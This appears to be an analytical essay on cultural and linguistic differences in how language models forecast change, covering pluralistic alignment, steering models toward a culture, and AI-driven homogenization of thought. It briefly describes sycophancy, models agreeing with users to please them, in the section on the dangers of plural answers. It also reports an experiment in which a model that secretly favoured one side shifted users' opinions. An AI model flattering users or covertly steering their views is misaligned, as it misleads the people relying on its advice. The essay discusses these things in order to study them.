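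| Model | Depression, English | Depression, Chinese | Therapist, English | Therapist, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 68.2 | 66.7 | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 46.1 |

A model that expected low moods to pass would recommend therapy less often, so the lower ratings in Chinese are consistent with that expectation. A simpler explanation for DeepSeek is that it rated the friend as less depressed in Chinese. It gave exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, which suggests that it treated the message as a standard case of mild depression. ChatGPT's therapy recommendations fell by 9 points while its depression ratings fell by only 1.5, so severity probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

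Stigma could explain the rest. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B a questionnaire about how ashamed a person would feel to seek psychological help. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen averaged 2.41 and 2.20. GPT-4o also produced the ChatGPT ratings, so there is direct evidence that in Chinese it associates therapy with more shame, but no comparable evidence that it expects depression to pass more easily.

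Xu and Hu also had the models sort social media posts into four levels of depression, from minimal to severe. GPT-4o underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. For Qwen, the numbers were 46 and 17. Overall accuracy differed by no more than 3 percentage points between the languages, so comparing accuracy alone would have largely missed this pattern. The Chinese posts were machine-translated from English, which may have weakened some expressions of distress, though another translation gave broadly similar results.

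Both mental health studies asked about the present, and neither asked how the friend would probably feel in three months without treatment. Present severity doesn't settle that question, because a person can be severely depressed today and likely to recover within months, or mildly depressed for years. The therapist experiment also told the models in every condition to answer as someone from China or the United States, so it didn't measure how they answer by default.

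### Stories that return to tradition

Stories show which developments a model presents as natural, although they aren't advice. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories from the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story" and its equivalent for 235 other countries and territories. They combined word counts with a close reading of stories from selected countries.

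In most of the stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town or village where people have lost touch with their traditions, then organises a festival or other community event that revives the place. The nationality mainly changed the scenery, with fjords and forest spirits in the Norwegian stories and olive trees in the Palestinian ones. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot, in which a young man called Askeladden leaves home for good and wins a princess and half a kingdom.

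Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the stories favour stability over change and tradition over growth. That fairly describes the values in the stories, but it doesn't make their plots linear. When a declining town recovers, its trend has reversed, whereas a model that expected strictly linear change would have the town keep declining.

The plot could also come from the prompt. Asking for a story that represents a nation encourages a model to include heritage and local customs, and most stories need a problem and a solution. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the prompt or the model caused the similarity. They also suggest that developers' efforts to prevent violent or offensive output may partly explain the mild conflicts and peaceful endings. A closer test would be to give a model the first half of a story, such as a lottery win or a bankruptcy, and count how often the character's luck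 reverses in the second half.

### Expecting a reversal, or just being reassuring?

Hopeful advice could instead come from post-training, because raters may have rewarded encouraging replies. After bad news, reassurance looks just like an expectation that the situation will reverse.

Advice after good news can distinguish a model that predicts reversals from one that offers reassurance. A lottery winner should get a warning that the luck may turn from the first, and an assurance that there are good times ahead from the second. Ji and colleagues' 2001 stories about Joan, who loses her job, and Sharon, who wins $10,000, are a suitable pair for this comparison.

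A tester could ask a model for the percentage chance *B* that things will improve after bad news and the chance *W* that they will get worse after good news. The average, (*B* + *W*)/2, measures how strongly the model expects reversal. Half the difference, (*B* − *W*)/2, measures reassurance. The numbers below are invented.

| Tendency | *B* | *W* | Expected reversal | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
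| Linear | 30% | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| Reversal | 70% | 70% | 70 | 0 |
| Reassuring | 70% | 30% | 50 | +20 |
| Pessimistic | 30% | 70% | 50 | −20 |

A real model could combine these tendencies. If it gave 65% and 35% in English but 75% and 45% in Chinese, its reassurance score would be 15 in both languages, while its expectation of reversal would be 50 in English and 60 in Chinese. A test that used only bad news would also show a 10-point rise, but that rise could come from either a stronger expectation of reversal or a more encouraging tone in Chinese.

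Most people who lose a job eventually find another, so a high value of *B* for that event may only reflect knowledge of the labor market. Comparing the same events in two languages removes much of this problem. The tester should also state the country and reverse some of the questions, as in an expectation-of-change task.

Reassurance is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. In *OptimismBench*, post-training made some model families more optimistic and others less so. GPT-5.2's advice to cut spending after a job loss was cautious rather than encouraging. Won and Hu also found that models posing as native speakers used more positive language than models answering in those languages. Yet the posing models chose confrontation more often and gave less help with planning, so a warm tone doesn't guarantee a hopeful forecast or gentle advice.

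A tester could separate comfort from prediction by asking the model to write a letter to the accountant and, in a separate conversation, to give a researcher an estimate of the accountant's chance of finding work within three months. If the letter is more hopeful in Chinese but the estimate is the same, the difference is probably in tone.

The tester could then state the forecast in the prompt, for instance that 60% of people in her position find work within three months. If the Chinese and English advice differed because the model's forecasts differed, the gap should shrink. Any remaining gap is more likely to come from values, caution or ideas about what a good adviser should say.

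## Which expectation a model should use with people of different outlooks

A shop owner tells a model that sales have fallen for three quarters in a row and asks whether to close. A model that expects trends to continue would predict a fourth fall and lean towards advising the owner to close, while one that expects reversals would lean towards advising the owner to stay open. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on synthetic series showed that developers can change which expectation a model uses, so they have to decide whether it should use the same expectation for every owner.

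*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. An "Overton pluralistic" model gives the range of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) Such a model would tell the owner that sales could keep falling, level off or recover, and give reasons for each.

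A "steerably pluralistic" model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer chooses. If the owner asked for the view of someone who believes that good times always follow bad ones, the model would make the case for staying open.

A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 56% of the shop owners in a city expect falling sales to recover, about 56 of every 100 replies should predict a recovery. This would be a bad way to advise one of those owners, who asks once and would get a randomly drawn answer. It would suit a landlord who wants to know how many tenants are thinking of leaving. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, and warn against it where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support.

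### Should a prediction depend on who asks?

There is a simple argument against using any of this for expectations of change:

1. What the owner wants to know is a prediction.
2. The evidence supports some predictions better than others.
3. A model should give the best-supported prediction.
4. The owner's culture doesn't affect which prediction that is.

So two owners in the same position should get the same prediction, wherever they come from. Sorensen and colleagues similarly see less need for pluralism when there is a single correct objective, such as winning a two-player game.

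The owner wants more than a prediction, though. Closing would be a loss to someone who hoped to leave the shop to a daughter, and a relief to someone who has wanted to retire for years. The farmer's neighbours overlooked this kind of difference when they assumed that losing the horse was bad. It is a good reason for a model to vary its advice about closing, but not the probability it gives that sales will cover the rent by next summer.

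The claim about evidence is weakest when there isn't much of it. Suppose one forecaster starts out as if they had already seen 10 similar shops, of which 6 recovered, and another as if they had seen 10, of which 3 recovered. They then both learn that *k* of *n* comparable shops recovered. Their new estimates are

(6 + *k*)/(10 + *n*) and (3 + *k*)/(10 + *n*).

If they learn that 2 of 5 shops recovered, they will estimate 53% and 33%. If they learn that 200 of 500 shops recovered, they will both estimate about 40%. A folk theory of change works like the starting estimate, so it matters a lot to an owner who has nine months of sales figures and nothing to compare them with.

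Even here, the owner's nationality is no reason to choose 53% over 33%. It indicates what the owner might expect, but has no bearing on how often shops recover. Because the evidence is thin, a model should tell every owner that the chance is somewhere between a third and a half, and that figures from similar shops would narrow the range.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on the rules that should govern how AI systems form and express beliefs, contrasts a "Platonic" approach, which enforces one correct standard of reasoning, with a "Liberal" one, which sets procedures that inquirers could reasonably accept and leaves the conclusions open. People who expect trends to continue and people who expect them to reverse could both accept a procedure of looking up comparable shops, recording a forecast and scoring it later. Neither group seems likely to accept a procedure that gives them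 different odds because of their nationality. So even the Liberal approach, which seems more open to pluralism, doesn't support predictions that vary with the user's culture.

The definition of a reasonable answer should also be stricter for predictions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Popularity may be a fair test for answers about values, but not for forecasts. Most of the Euro-Canadian students in the coin-tossing experiment expected winning streaks to continue, but a model shouldn't include that prediction in its range of answers just because many people would agree with it.

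### Where the shop is and where the owner is from

Even if a shop owner's culture doesn't affect the best prediction, the country where the shop is does, because shops may recover more often in a fast-growing economy. A model should therefore give a Canadian who owns a shop in Chengdu the odds for shops in Chengdu.

The language of the question can be evidence about the location. Suppose that half of struggling shops recover in China and 30% in Canada, that 90% of the owners who ask in Chinese have shops in China, and that 5% of those who ask in English do. If all the other shops are in Canada, a model that doesn't know the location should put the chance of recovery at

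0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%

when the question is in Chinese, and at 31% when it is in English. Once the owner mentions that the shop is in Toronto, both answers should be 30%. If they still differ, the model is using the language for something other than finding the shop.

Some evidence suggests that language carries useful context of this kind. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of locally grounded tasks in 14 languages, a model's accuracy fell by about 8 points when the researchers translated the questions into English. They suspect that translation removes cultural context.

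But a model's answers can also differ between languages because it is less accurate in one of them. *KatotohananQA* (2025) found that models answered a test of truthfulness correctly 95% of the time in English and 84% in Filipino, though GPT-5 did equally well in both. A worse forecast in Filipino shouldn't be mistaken for an adaptation to a Filipino outlook.

The best models can be very consistent across languages on some questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot measures in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the measures, but a model from Mistral did so on only half. It voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

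In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the histories of different countries, and translating the prompts changed the scores less than switching models did. The models often reasoned in English even when prompted in another language, which could explain part of that stability. Neither study had models make forecasts, but both show that developers can't attribute large gaps between languages to language models in general.

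Simulation is the one task where a model should sometimes give a poorly supported prediction. If the landlord asks what the tenants expect, the model should report their expectations even if most of them are wrong. This is less of an exception than it seems, because the share of tenants who expect a recovery is a fact that the model can get right or wrong. Their culture matters to the answer because the question is about their expectations.

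### The case for plural answers, and its dangers

So far, the argument allows a range of predictions when evidence is thin and different advice for people with different stakes. A stronger case for pluralism concerns what happens when a great many people ask the same model. Suppose advisers' estimates of the chance of recovery have errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*. The error in the average of *n* estimates then has a standard deviation of

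20 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With 100 advisers whose errors are independent, the typical error of the average estimate is 2 points. It rises to about 14 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 if all the owners use one model that always gives the same estimate. If the owners in a town ask different people, some will close too early and others will stay open too long. If they all ask one model whose estimates are too pessimistic, many will close at once, and the empty street may then drive customers away from the remaining shops.

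In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) cite research showing that groups of people who reason in different ways can outperform groups of the most able individuals, and that decisions in complex systems can get worse when everyone adopts the same method, even if it is the best one available. They also acknowledge that people who reason differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate.

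This is a good argument for having several independent forecasters, but a poor one for matching forecasts to nationality. If a model gave every Chinese-speaking owner one forecast and every English-speaking owner another, everyone within each of these large groups would make the same mistake. A town would benefit more from models trained by different companies on different data, or from one model that shows each owner how the same facts could support different forecasts.

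Matching forecasts to nationality would also stereotype people. A model that assumed Chinese speakers expect reversals would usually have been wrong about the students in the basketball experiment. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) found that models' answers were less varied than people's for every demographic group it tested. It also found that prompts with names typical of Black men or women tended to produce more realistic portrayals than prompts that stated the identity. Sourati and colleagues quote an example in which a model playing someone with impaired vision began its view on immigration by mentioning that it couldn't see the border.

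Another danger is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A shop owner who believes that bad times always turn may enjoy hearing a model say so, but learns nothing from it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic conversation needs scoping, signalling and repair. With the shop owner, the model would present its forecast as one of several reasonable views (scoping) and mention any evidence against the owner's view (signalling). It would change its forecast if the owner produced a full order book, but not if the owner just insisted (repair).

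Another problem is that two people can get different odds for the same event. Suppose two partners own the shop. One asks in Chinese and is told there is a 56% chance of recovery, while the other asks in English and is told 36%. They could now make a bet in which the first pays the second $46 for a promise of $100 if sales recover. Each would expect to gain $10 on average, but they can't both be right, because the bet only moves money between them. They will also find it harder to agree about the shop, since each can cite the same model.

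OpenAI's published rules point towards consistency. Its *Model Spec* (2025) forbids personalization and localization from overriding its more binding principles, except to comply with the law. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A forecast isn't quite a fact, but giving a probability of 56% instead of 36% surely changes the substance.

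### Does steering to a culture work?

Some users will still want a model to adopt a particular outlook, and researchers who simulate populations need models that can. The evidence on whether models can do this comes almost entirely from surveys of values.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They compared four ways of asking: only translating the question, telling the model that the user was from a particular country, telling it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer.

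The researchers measured the distance between each model's answer and the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the human answers than a plain English prompt did. Negative numbers mean the model moved further from them.

| Model | Translated question | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict such a person's answer |
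|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone barely changed three models' results and made Qwen's worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming a country. Gemini's top score is less impressive than it looks because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of those questions.

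The improvements are modest. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, so about four fifths of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring, because the models seem to have given one answer per question for each country and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer is 0.4 away.

Models' answers moved closer to people's mainly on prominent topics such as religion, gender roles and work, and the models did less well on trust in institutions and democracy. They may do even worse on expectations of change, because people write far more about how religious a country is than about whether its shopkeepers expect sales to recover.

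Other studies also find that steering is unreliable. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that prompts in Chinese improved simulations of Chinese opinion on a few issues, such as capitalism, but not consistently. In Luther and Brown's study of American and Chinese models, telling the six models in English to answer as people from China reduced their total distance from Chinese survey answers by 30%, about twice as much as translating the survey did, but GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models still didn't come close. In their six-country study, Luther and Brown found that cultural prompting brought seven of eight models closer overall to the countries named, but moved Llama 3.1 about 27% further away.

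Changing the model's internal activity directly may work better than naming a culture in the prompt. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), Gemma-2-9B's answers to prompts that named no culture were closest to the United States or Britain 60% of the time. In most of the setups tested, adjusting the activity in the model's layers produced more faithful and less obvious cultural content than naming the culture did. This requires access to the model's internals, which most users don't have.

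Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questions whether a model that matches a culture on a narrow set of issues will match it on others, and concludes that survey-based tests of cultural alignment have serious limitations. A model that can imitate Chinese people's answers about religion may therefore be unable to imitate their forecasts.

### How steering flattens a population

A model may also match a country's average answer without matching how much people's answers vary. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models were told to answer as people from a country, their answers varied much less than those of real people there. It proposes building the simulated people from the range of values in real survey data rather than from what a model associates with the country's name.

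Post-training may be part of the cause. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's before and after post-training, using a measure that is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. Gemma 7B's distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers and from 0.36 to 0.52 for American answers. Most of the other models' answers also moved further from people's, though all of these models are now old.

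Further training on cultural data can make the problem worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They scored each model on alignment (how closely its answers matched those of the people it was imitating) and diversity (how much its answers differed when it imitated people from different countries).

Alignment rose in all six models, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell from 17.5–31.2 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. In one version of Gemma 2 it fell to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whichever country it was imitating. The fine-tuned models picked the most common human answer more often than people did.

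Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is that neural networks tend to learn simple internal patterns. The alignment score also helps to explain how the two results can go together. Suppose 60% of a country's shop owners expect a recovery, and a model knows nothing else about the owner it is imitating. If it always predicts a recovery, it will match the real owner 60% of the time. If it predicts a recovery 60% of the time, as a faithful simulation of the population should, it will match only

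0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. A developer who looked only at that score would prefer the model that had erased the minority.

Flattening also appears outside surveys. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people and six models wrote clues for pictures. 43% of the people's clues relied on some cultural knowledge, while the models almost never used any. Prompting the models for more figurative language made their clues more figurative but didn't make them draw more on cultural knowledge. The prompt didn't ask for cultural references, though, and one that did might have worked.

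### Do models make people reason alike?

If people adopt a model's expectations, a default that favors continuity could weaken folk theories that favor reversal, and vice versa. Sourati and colleagues argue that models are already making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. They describe a feedback loop in which models favor common patterns, users pick these up, and developers train new models on what those users write.

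The evidence is strongest for language. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that variation in the complexity of people's writing fell by 21 to 50% when models polished it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which a model's suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western.

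A newer experiment shows that AI drafts can shift people's writing toward either directness or indirectness. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write awkward emails to a boss in their own languages. Each worker wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

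| Change from the email written alone | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 3.70 fewer markers | 0.23 from their usual number |
| American participants | 0.53 from their usual number | 4.90 more markers |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. That's true of the emails, but it may be weak evidence of how the writers think. On average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, and anyone who sends a draft nearly unchanged will seem to shift further when the draft is further from their usual style. The researchers also chose strongly contrasting drafts and excluded people who didn't request both, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese.

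Evidence about ideas and opinions is more relevant to folk theories. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI and found a small but significant increase in similarity. The increase was larger when the task limited the possible ideas. *AI与人* ("AI and People") (Liu Xia, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a comparison of 22 models with 102 people in which the models' ideas were individually more original than the people's but more like one another.

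Models can change people's judgments too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), when a model gave reasons for its moral recommendations, people went along with them about as often as they went along with a human majority. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model that secretly favored one side, and their opinions moved towards that side afterwards. A model that explains to thousands of owners why falling sales usually keep falling might therefore change what they expect in other situations.

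No published experiment appears to have tested this, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask Chinese and Canadian participants to continue a set of graphs, have a model advise them on some unrelated forecasts, and give them new graphs a few weeks later. If the two groups' forecasts were closer together than before, the model would have changed how they forecast and not just what they wrote.

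Some convergence would be welcome. If shop owners used to guess anything from 10 to 90% and now all say 40% because a model showed them the figures for 500 similar shops, they have learned something. Convergence is harmful when they agree without evidence, or stop thinking of reasons why their own shop might be different. It also isn't inevitable. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help made students' essays better but more alike in structure, and that a different prompt to the same model could make them more varied. In Liu's article, the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points out that new local cultures kept emerging during globalization even as the number of languages fell. According to the article, people already avoid phrases that sound like AI, though stock expectations are much harder to notice than stock phrases.

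### Treating forecasts, advice and simulations separately

Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that developers should treat "adapt to this user", "answer as this person" and "predict this person's answer" as three different requests. The shop owner's question needs similar distinctions.

For forecasts, a developer would have to check that a model gives the same probability in every language when the facts and the shop's location are the same. The developer would also have to score the forecasts against what happened, because a model can be equally wrong in every language. A better prompt is unlikely to replace these checks. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts, including some that told models to think about how often similar events happen. None significantly improved accuracy once the researchers had allowed for the number of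 prompts they tried.

When giving advice, the model would keep the forecast fixed and ask what the owner stands to gain or lose. Suppose sales have a 40% chance of recovering, and staying open would earn $30,000 if they do. The model could then recommend staying open to an owner who would lose $10,000 if sales didn't recover, and closing to one who would lose $30,000, while giving both the same odds. It should also be able to explain how another outlook would judge the same facts, but only on request and with a clear label.

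For simulations, the developer would need to know what the population expects and how much its members disagree. Developers can't learn this about shop owners from the human experiments, because most of the experiments tested students from a few countries. Researchers would have to survey people in many countries, asking everyone to forecast the same situations. Developers could then compare the full spread of the model's answers with that of people's answers, using a score that doesn't reward the model for always giving the majority's answer.

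A single question can involve all three tasks. The owner might write, "My father says sales always come back. Should I listen to him and stay open?" A good reply would explain why the father might think so, give the odds of recovery for similar shops in the area, and ask how many more bad months the owner could afford.
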